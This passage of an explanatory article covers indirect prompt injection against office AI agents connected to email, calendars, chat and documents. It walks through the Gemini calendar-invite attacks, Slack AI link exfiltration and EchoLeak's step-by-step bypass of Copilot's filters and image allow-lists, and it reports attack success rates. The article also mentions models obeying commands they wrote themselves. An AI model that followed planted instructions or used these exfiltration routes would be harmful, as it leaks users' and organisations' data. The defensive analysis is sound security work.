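# AI agents with access to email, calendars, chat and shared documents: data leaks and manipulation inside organisations

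## What are these agents, and why can they be turned against their own organisation?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as searching mail or sending a message, and acting on the results. Companies connect agents to email, calendars, team chat and shared documents. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text for its user, an office agent can also write to the user's colleagues, move the user's meetings and edit the user's files. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, works across mail, Teams chats and meetings, and Office documents, where customers add 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages every week, as Spataro reports in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026).

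Estimates of how widely organisations use such agents depend heavily on what is counted. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed 30 million paid seats in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). The underlying office suite had 470 million paid seats in October, according to company results cited in Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026), so roughly one seat in sixteen included Copilot. Microsoft gave no newer Copilot seat count that month, but its chief executive told analysts that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, as Millward reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its console for managing agents, since the console's launch in May. That total includes agents built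 for any purpose, and some may not be in use.

Surveys suggest more modest adoption. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenues above a billion dollars, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Official US figures are lower still. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI of any kind at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Most firms are small, however, so the share of firms using AI can differ greatly from the share of workers they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function,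 but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. None of these sources gives the most useful figure here, the number of agents that can read and send a person's mail.

### How an agent works through a task

Consider a finance manager whose assistant can read her mail, including mail from outside the company, and can use her calendar, her team's chat and a shared budget document. She asks it to find out which suppliers have announced price changes this month and to update the budget. The work then goes round a loop:

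1. Her request enters the agent's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do next.
2. The model produces a tool call. This consists of the name of a tool and the details to run it with, here a search of her mailbox for messages about prices.
3. Retrieval, the automatic search that picks emails, files and messages for the agent, returns five emails. The surrounding software adds their text to the context.
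4. From this longer context the model produces another tool call, to open the budget document, whose contents join the context as well.
5. The model changes two figures, posts a note in the team chat and finally writes a reply that contains no tool call. That ends the loop.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, formalises this. At step $t$ the context is $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the agent's actions so far and the $O$ terms are what the tools have returned. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. It matters more for security that the finance manager wrote only $T_u$. After a single mailbox search, other people may well have written most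 of the context, including some she has never met.

### What connectors and permissions allow

A connector lets an agent read from or write to an application. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its support pages that connectors let Claude retrieve data and take actions in other services, with the same permissions as the person using it. The agent therefore cannot open a file that the person cannot open.

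This is delegated permission, meaning that the agent acts with a user's own rights. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of a user named Tom can read only the files Tom could already open, whether he created them, a colleague shared them with him or he belongs to a team that has access. The agent can therefore reach only what the organisation has granted the application and the user may also access.

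The rule keeps an intern's AI assistant out of the payroll, but it doesn't limit an assistant's access to what its current task requires. If the finance manager can open salary tables and the papers for an unannounced acquisition, so can her assistant, even when it is only looking for price changes.

Products differ in how readily they let agents act. The Gmail connection from xAI, which makes the Grok models, is read-only by default, and administrators can enable changes and sending separately. Anthropic's Gmail connector can search, read, draft, send, reply to and forward emails, and open attachments. It asks for the user's approval before sending anything unless it is in a setting called Auto mode, though on business plans account owners can let members skip this step. Approval is also required by default for sharing, moving and deleting files in Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's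 *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

Some agents use a shared credential or their own instead of the user's access rights. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach everything that credential can reach. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for team channels, connects to Google's services with its own credential by default. In such a channel, what the agent can fetch does not depend on what any one member is allowed to see.

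### Injection

In an indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent is manipulated when someone without authority steers its actions in this way.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the problem in full in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on misusing language models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker can therefore manipulate the model without access to the victim's system, by putting text where the model will retrieve it, such as on a web page that a search will find or in an email to the victim.

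They tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and on mock applications they built, including one that could read and send email and look up contacts. In the mock mail client, a single incoming message led the model to read the address book and forward the planted text to everyone in it, whose own assistants might then do the same. On Bing Chat, planted text told the model to coax a user into revealing his real name without specifying how, and the model came up with its own method of persuasion. They also found that Bing Chat's filters blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they arrived inside a web page. These demonstrations used prepared material and reported no success rates, so they showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

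In the finance manager's case, the planted text might be in one of the five emails about prices. It enters the context at step 3 along with everything else. The model then chooses its next action based on a context that an outsider has partly written, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

Agents can be turned against their own organisation because the language models behind them cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. He distinguishes injection, in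 which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into producing something its maker forbids. He says developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

He et al. distinguish two ways an injection can divert an agent. It can trigger a tool call the task does not need, such as forwarding a contract when the manager asked only for a budget update. It can also change the details of the tool calls without changing their sequence, so that the agent updates the budget but enters the attacker's figure. The second kind is harder to stop because it uses only tools the task needs, so removing the others does not prevent it.

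### The confused deputy

A version of this problem arose in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, as Norm Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers could tell the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, which file to save debugging notes in. Tymshare also let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and that directory held the company's billing records. When one customer entered the name of the billing file as the place for his debugging notes, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

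The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on his behalf. Hardy traced the fault to a program running "with authority stemming from two sources", with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. He added that the code for saving debugging notes was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Office agents can go wrong in the same way. A planted instruction may do little harm while an assistant can only summarise mail for its user, but it could do more once an administrator allows the assistant to send mail.

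*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells security software, applies the comparison to AI agents, and it fits well. The finance manager's assistant has her access rights and reads text from anyone who writes to her. When it acts on a planted instruction, the mail server and the document store receive a valid request from an authorised account, so the request passes their access checks.

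Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would save debugging notes only through a reference that the customer had supplied, and the customer could not supply one for the billing file. This works because the compiler has separate pieces of code for its two jobs, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separate pieces. It processes the manager's request and the supplier's email in the same calculation, so any record of who asked for what has to be kept outside the model.

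### Three ingredients in one mailbox

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous combinations of tools. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content to get the agent to collect private data and send it out. This last step is exfiltration, which means moving information out of the organisation, or past an internal boundary, without permission. An exit route is any action or automatic request that can carry information out.

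An ordinary mailbox supplies all three ingredients. It contains private data, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages to any other address. The finance manager's assistant would therefore meet the definition with its mail connector alone, without access to the calendar, chat or budget.

Removing an agent's permission to send messages still leaves other ways for data to get out. Willison counts any web request as a possible exit route, including one that loads an image, as well as any link that the user clicks. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on such routes, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, classed it as another case of the trifecta. According to Willison, vendors have promptly fixed nearly all the reported cases, usually by closing the exit route involved. These fixes protect the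 product as shipped, but they don't cover tools with their own exit routes that a customer adds later.

The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, so it misses some other attacks inside an organisation. For example, an attacker can put a false figure in the budget if the agent reads untrusted content and has permission to edit the document. The attack doesn't require private data or a way to send data out.

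### Four kinds of harm, with and without an attacker

The damage falls into four kinds. Each can follow from an injection, but each can also happen when the agent simply misjudges the situation. The finance manager's assistant could plausibly cause any of them:

| Harm | A manipulated agent | An agent that errs unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | Sends the acquisition papers to an outside address | Attaches the whole budget to a reply that needed one line of it |
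| Messaging the wrong audience | Posts confidential figures in a channel that a contractor, who planted the text, can read | Posts salary figures in the team chat |
| Deceiving colleagues | Asks the payments clerk, in the manager's name, to use new bank details | Tells the team that a supplier has agreed to a price it has only proposed |
| Altering documents | Enters a cost that favours one bidder | Replaces a formula with a fixed number |

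The audience of a message, file or event is everyone who can read it once the agent has sent or saved it, whether or not the agent or its user meant them to. Deception works partly because a message from the manager's account carries her authority, and colleagues have little reason to suspect that she did not write it.

An attack through planted instructions and a mistake by the agent itself can look much the same, because a log may record only that the assistant sent a file to the wrong person. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Screening incoming mail for planted instructions cannot prevent a mistake that no outsider prompted, while limiting what the agent may send can reduce both problems.

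The line between them is also less sharp than the table suggests. He and colleagues exclude from their definition of the problem any case in which the user has handed the decision to outside content. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, the stranger can direct the agent by adding an item. Partial delegation is trickier. A user might ask an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's language may then legitimately determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, but an email to Carol would count as an attack. Busy people rarely give instructions that precise. A finance manager who asks her assistant to "deal with the supplier requests" has let outsiders influence much of what it does next, and it is not obvious which of their requests she would consider an abuse.

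## How does outside text come to steer an agent?

Planted text can steer an agent only if it reaches a place the agent can search, the agent loads it into its context during a task, and the model acts on it as an instruction.

### Getting in

Getting the text to arrive is the easiest of these for an outsider, because email, calendars and shared files are designed to receive things from other people. An invitation can put an event in someone's calendar before they have answered it, and a shared file's name appears among the recipient's documents. Chat is usually harder, because the sender must belong to the workspace, be a guest in it or persuade a member to paste the text.

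Outside text can steer an assistant even if the user never opens the message or invitation that contains it. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants by putting instructions in event titles and email subject lines, which an assistant reads when it lists what is new. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, which is everyone, and they point out that the stricter settings do little against a spouse, a boss or a colleague. Most of the finance manager's suppliers would also count as known senders.

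### Being retrieved

An email that sits unread among thousands of others does nothing until retrieval selects it. Many systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The system does the same with the query $q$ and returns the $K$ items whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it:

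$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A planted item therefore enters the context only if it scores higher than the $K$-th best genuine item. An instruction to forward contracts has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it will normally score too low to be included.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often a search fails to retrieve a planted instruction. They used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, took 100 queries from each and planted one malicious item per query. When the search returned five items ($K = 5$), the plain instruction was never among them in any collection. Many earlier experiments did not test this obstacle because their setup guaranteed retrieval, for instance by planting the text in the latest email and having the user ask about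 that email.

Chang and colleagues overcame this obstacle by putting a short string in front of the instruction, chosen by automated trial and error to pull the whole item closer to the expected query. They didn't need access to the embedding model's internals. They only had to submit text and see the resulting vectors, which cost about $0.21 per targeted query on OpenAI's service. Ten tokens or fewer were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. On the two hardest, about 15 tokens typically brought the retrieval rate above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the query.

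They then tested the method on real office emails from the published archive of the energy company Enron. For one employee's mailbox, they generated ten likely questions and planted one email for each. The agents often reworded a question before searching, which made a simpler attack that copied the expected question into the email less effective. In one task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the simpler attack's email was retrieved only 56% of the time, while the optimised string succeeded every time.

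Agents that retrieved a planted email did not always follow its instructions. When the email asked for a phishing link to be sent to all the user's contacts, GPT-4o complied in more than 90% of runs. When the email asked it to run a program that stole login keys, it complied in only 2% to 4%, but in a system of several cooperating agents that rate rose to between 72% and 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because the agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the original email.

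These results have two limits. The attacker has to guess both the question and the embedding model, and a string built for one model may fail on another. One built with a small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although strings built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues also tested only search by vector similarity, not systems that add keyword matching or re-rank the results with a second model, either of which might keep the planted item out of the results.

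Some requests involve no such contest. If a user asks what is on this week, a calendar tool can select events by date, and the results will include an invitation for Thursday whatever its title. The attacker still has to wait for the user to ask. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Gemini invitation attack, notes that querying the calendar activates the planted text but that activation is not guaranteed. EchoLeak likewise depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email to answer a later question.

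### Where the text sits in the task

An agent may also finish its work before it reaches the planted text. Rashidi (2026) tested this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* with 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories: stealing calendar data, redirecting email, stealing files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. Each scenario had a harmless goal and a planned sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of one tool at a time and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent took.

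With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the attack success rate fell from 60% when the text was in the first tool's output to 20% in the second and 10% in the third. It was zero in the fourth and fifth positions, which agents could reach only by making more calls than the task needed. Separating the runs that reached the text from those that did not explains most of the fall:

| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that followed it |
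|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

In one scenario, the user asked which meetings were scheduled that week. The agent emailed the attacker when the attacker's instruction was in the results of the calendar lookup. When the instruction was in the contact lookup that was supposed to come next, the agent answered from the calendar alone and never read it. File tasks were exposed for longer because an agent has to find and open a report before it can summarise it.

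The share of runs in which the agent followed the text after reaching it also falls down the table, from 12 of 18 to 2 of 7. There are too few runs to tell whether the model grew harder to steer as the task went on. Changing the step limit made almost no difference, since agents usually stopped well before reaching it.

Rashidi reports that two-thirds of the successful attacks came from the first tool's output, and suggests cleaning that output as a low-effort defence. That proportion was measured on short tasks, which the agent could often finish early. The finance manager's assistant has to read five supplier emails and a budget before it can finish, so it would reach text that an agent on a quicker task would not read.

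### Why the model takes it for a command

Once the text is in the context, the model has to identify where it came from. The surrounding software tags each stretch of text by role: standing instructions from the developer, the user's messages, output from tools, or the model's own reasoning or replies. Developers train models to follow text with a user tag and to treat text with a tool tag as information only. A command in a supplier's email arrives as tool output, so in principle the model should not follow it.

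In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to see whether the tags have that effect. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only what the tags changed. For each token, it gives $P(\text{user}\mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the model's internal state at that token. Ye and colleagues call this probability "Userness" and use it as a measure of how strongly the model represents the text as coming from its user.

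They then took messages from 200 real conversations and moved them from user tags into tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, whereas it should have dropped to about zero if the tags determined how the models represented the messages. The models still represented the messages as a user's because the text read like a user's.

Another experiment linked this to behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked an agent with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed it to the user. They measured the command's Userness before the agent wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

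This is good but not conclusive evidence that role confusion helps cause injection. The surrounding text might raise Userness and separately make the command more persuasive. Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role, which makes this explanation less likely. A stronger test would change the model's internal state directly without changing the text. The four models were also all open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the measurements do not cover the largest commercial systems.

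The same weakness can affect a company's own rules. Administrators often put rules for an agent in the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank everything else. Ye and colleagues found that the further this text was from the start, the less models represented it as standing instructions, and that inserting extra tags did not help. In a June 2026 write-up, they added that role confusion can happen without an attacker. Claude models have sometimes written text that sounds like a user's command and then followed it as though the user had sent it, which can mean that an agent in effect approves its own actions.

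A model may resist a command in outside text because it recognises that the command came from a tool and so has no authority, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on the second method, because models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against people who keep adjusting their wording. If so, training on more attacks helps a model recognise more patterns, but an attacker can still look for one that the training missed.

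It also interferes with legitimate work. If the finance manager tells her assistant to send the signed contract to the bank, the assistant should do it, but it should ignore the same sentence in a supplier's email. The wording can't distinguish the two cases, and a model trained to distrust such requests will sometimes refuse its own user. Ye and colleagues don't rule out fixing the fault through training, but they say the training would have to teach models to track where text came from, and they leave open how to do that.

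### A calendar invitation that steered Gemini

Nassi and colleagues combined these steps in an attack on Gemini, a product in public use. They worked only on their own accounts and reported their findings to Google in February 2025, six months before publication. At the time, a central model in Gemini, called the orchestrator, handled the conversation with the user and passed tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and the phone. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent had its own private context. These restrictions were meant to prevent a compromised calendar agent from, for example, opening a window in the user's home.

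The attack went through the orchestrator instead:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with an instruction in its title, and the event appears in the victim's calendar.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. The calendar agent returns the events to the orchestrator, and the instruction comes with them.
3. The instruction makes the action depend on a later reply, such as a word of thanks. Gemini lists the meetings as usual.
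4. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator treats this as the awaited signal and starts the tool that the attacker chose.

The delayed trigger postpones the harmful action from the turn in which Gemini reads the outside text to a later turn that the user starts. The orchestrator is then responding to its user and is allowed to start other agents. A safeguard that checks for suspicious actions only right after a calendar lookup would miss the harmful action. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier used a delayed trigger to alter Gemini's long-term memory.

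Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in five classes, which differ mainly in how far the attacker's influence spreads. The first class changed only what Gemini said, producing abuse, an advertisement or a link that could be used for phishing. The second planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, for which they relied on Rehberger's demonstration. In the third, the calendar agent misused its tools to delete or add events. The fourth used a calendar invitation to control home devices, opening a window, switching on a boiler and turning on the lights. The fifth reached other apps on Android phones, starting a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, estimating the victim's location from a web request, and sending out the titles of six meetings. They also describe a worm that would mail itself to the victim's contacts.

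For an office, the meeting titles and the deleted events matter more than the boiler. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Their likelihood scores reflect how little skill, time and equipment an attacker would need. The researchers did not measure how often the attack works when repeated, so the 73% is not a success rate.

Google asked for 90 days to prepare a response. In its statement, which the paper includes in full, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working. It also thanked them for helping to close off a new kind of attack and said it had sped up work on its defences. Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many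 variations and says the defences held.

Another attack using a calendar invitation worked within months. The security company Miggo disclosed it in January 2026. The event's description contained an instruction in plain language that did not look suspicious. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* explains that nothing happened until the victim asked an ordinary question, such as whether a certain day was free. Gemini then wrote a summary of the victim's meetings, including private ones, into a new calendar event. Google has since fixed this flaw too, according to OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026). The attack suggests that Google's earlier fixes blocked particular methods but left the underlying confusion in place, though it does not show that they failed against the attacks they were built for.

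### Will stronger models learn to ignore it?

This weakness may be temporary, since models have improved quickly at almost everything else and there is evidence that they are improving here too. In Rashidi's scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but newer model, never followed the planted text. That result is weakened by the 9 of 20 runs with the text in the first position in which the model called no tools and so never saw the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and still did not obey.

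Larger models have done better in recent tests. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous Opus model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

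However, Opus 5's attack success rate was zero only with extra software that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without that software the rate was 3.7%, The Decoder reports, while Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's smaller range of models, did better at 0.93%. So resistance does not simply rise with general ability. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which would still matter for an assistant that reads hundreds of outside messages a week.

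An attack's success also depends on where the model is working and how many times the attacker tries. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, VentureBeat reported. With safeguards, the figure by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Attackers can easily send more emails, so the figure for repeated attempts is often the more relevant one.

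Greater ability might also make a model easier to manipulate. Chang and colleagues compared 11 open models that answered questions from retrieved documents and found that those trained to follow instructions were generally easier to hijack, because they also followed planted instructions more faithfully. Larger models were no safer. These models are well behind today's best, and their developers may have done little to train them against injection, so the result is better evidence about the effects of size and obedience alone than about what deliberate training can achieve.

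The objection is therefore partly right. Newer models ignore much of the planted text that older ones followed, and an attacker using a known method is much less likely to succeed than in 2025. But the evidence does not show that newer models do this by identifying where the text came from. If it did, a company could expect them to resist attacks nobody has tried.

A model that never follows instructions in email could still be influenced by what the email says. If a supplier's message states a false price, it contains no instruction to ignore, and the finance manager's assistant has been asked to use the information it finds. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tone of a page might also shift a model's judgement. For example, an enthusiastic product description might make a shopping agent more inclined to buy. They report some early signs of this but say there is almost no research on it.

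## By what routes does information leave?

An attacker who has steered an agent still needs a way to get a copy of the information to a place they can read. The finance assistant may have the acquisition papers in its context, next to the planted text, but the attacker can't see that context.

The most obvious route is for the agent to share information openly, by sending an email, sharing a file, posting in a channel or creating an event. The application carries out the request under the user's name and normally keeps a record, so anyone who checks the sent folder or the sharing list can find the leak. Some tools that seem only to read can also send information out. To open a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain any text the agent puts there. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw of this kind, since fixed, in which Gemini's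 browsing tool could leak a user's saved information and location.

Automatic requests can leak information even if the agent has no tool for sending it, because other software acts on the text the agent writes. If an answer includes an image, the user's browser fetches it from the address in the answer. Many chat applications fetch a page as soon as someone posts a link to it, so that they can show a preview. Document services process stored files in the background and may follow the links inside them. The stolen text is part of the requested address, so the attacker, who runs the server at that address, can read it in the server's log even if the image doesn't exist.

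Agents can also leak data through code. Some assistants write and run short programs, for example to add up figures in a spreadsheet. A program with a network connection can send data to any server, so vendors run these programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to stop data from leaving.

### A calendar entry as the way out

The Gemini flaw that Miggo disclosed in January 2026 let information leave through a visible action. Gemini created a calendar event containing a summary of the victim's meetings. The planted instruction also included the reply Gemini should give afterwards. When a user asked whether Saturday was free, Gemini answered that it was a free time slot, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). This plausible answer gave the user no reason to look for a new entry.

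Whether the attacker could read that entry depended on the calendar's settings. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports without qualification that the attacker had access to it, but Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, wrote that the event was visible to the attacker in "many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says "some" rather than "many". Companies often let staff see the details of each other's events but rarely show them to strangers, so the attack looks most dangerous when it comes from someone who can already see the victim's calendar, such as a colleague or a contractor with an account.

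In that case the meeting details never leave Google Calendar. They move from entries marked private to one that more people can read, so monitoring outgoing web traffic for suspicious addresses would not detect the leak. Checking the instruction itself would reveal little either, because, as Eliyahu points out, a user might reasonably ask for a summary of the day's meetings in a new event. The request did harm because of who wrote it and who could read the result.

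Google has fixed the flaw, and no victim is publicly known. Miggo has since promoted the case in a webinar, *Don't Accept This Invite! How We Weaponized Google Calendar to Break Gemini*, which calls Gemini a "silent corporate spy" and offers a framework for securing a company's own agents. Eliyahu's sentence about configurations is much less dramatic than the advertisement and a better guide to the risk.

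### Slack AI and the link that needed a click

Early demonstrations in office software often relied on a link that the victim had to click. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed this in Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions from a workspace's messages. An attacker with an account in the workspace posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asked Slack AI for an access key stored in a private channel, the assistant retrieved both messages. It replied with a link to log in again that contained the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker, who had no access to the private channel.

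Slack first replied that this was intended behaviour, because every member of a workspace can search its public channels. That explains why Slack AI found the planted message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about the key in the private channel. Slack later said that it had patched a problem that arose only in limited circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

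By June 2025 Willison had seen the same attack work in a dozen products. Planted text makes the assistant look up private data and put it in the address of a link. The data is sent only when someone clicks the link, so the user was the last safeguard.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak removed that safeguard in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711, and its severity score is 9.3 out of 10, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. Itay Ravia, who heads the team, published its account of the attack, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later analysed it as a case study. The chain ran as follows:

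1. The attacker emails an employee. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, so it wrote one long message that covered many ordinary office subjects and repeated the instruction under each. A question on any of those subjects could then retrieve the email.
2. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions misses it. The email reads as a request to the person who received it, and the filter does not recognise it as an instruction to an AI.
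3. The employee asks Copilot a work question, and the email enters the context alongside internal material. Copilot follows the instruction, picks out the most sensitive item it can find and writes it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot's software should now delete the image, because it removes links to outside sites. It fails to recognise a less common way of writing them, and the image stays.
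5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft allows Copilot's page to load images only from a list of approved domains, which rules out the attacker's server. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list. That service fetches whatever address it receives, and so passes the data on to the attacker.

According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack needed a relay because Copilot could not send email on its own at the time. Aim Labs first tried a SharePoint service that also fetched outside addresses, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service had no such requirement.

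The attack was more serious than the older ones for two reasons. The attacker did not need to know what the company kept in its files, because Copilot itself selected the most sensitive information. The attack also did not depend on a mistake by the employee. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. However, a single attack exposed less than a stolen password would, because it could not take the whole mailbox. It could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, including earlier messages in the conversation and the files Copilot had fetched.

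Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public announcement followed on 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Ravia goes further, saying Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Users could not have known whether they were affected, because the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it and any visible trace would have looked like a broken image. Microsoft was in a better position to check, because stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

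Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into concrete data theft from a live AI system, and they describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison treats it as an extended version of a familiar leak. Both have a point, but Willison's description fits better, because stealing data through a web address was already well known and EchoLeak had no more known victims than the attacks Reddy and Gujral call theoretical. Aim Labs did add a new way to get past four separate safeguards without the user clicking anything.

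### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia considers "prompt injection" too broad a term to build defences around and proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation", for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider emailed Copilot instructions to choose a secret from material the outsider had never seen. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that reaches protected files through a more privileged one. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, but here the two sources of authority are in one context.

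He argues for a new term by citing a precedent from ordinary software. "Buffer overflow" covers several kinds of fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Singling out one kind, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection called the stack canary, a known value placed in memory that the program checks for damage before continuing.

The term "scope violation" usefully distinguishes injections that move inside information at an outsider's request from those that don't, such as planted text that makes an assistant insult its user. It also shifts attention from how a message is worded to whose data it touches. The filter in EchoLeak misjudged the wording, whereas software can in principle record where data came from.

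It can be hard to tell what a user has consented to. Suppose a supplier emails to ask when the company will pay an invoice, and the finance manager tells her AI assistant to answer. The email leads the assistant to look up internal payment records, as she wanted. But she didn't say which records it could use, and if the email also asks what other suppliers charge, the assistant has to work out that her permission doesn't cover that. A strict rule against using internal data in response to outside text would block a lot of ordinary correspondence, but a looser rule would require a judgment about how much a busy person had agreed to.

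Aim Security also had a product to sell. Ravia recommends the company's real-time guardrail to readers who want protection, saying that it can protect any agent and that existing public guardrails do not stop scope violations. Microsoft's fix confirms that the flaw was real, but it is not evidence that Aim's guardrail would have caught the attack.

### One click on a trusted address

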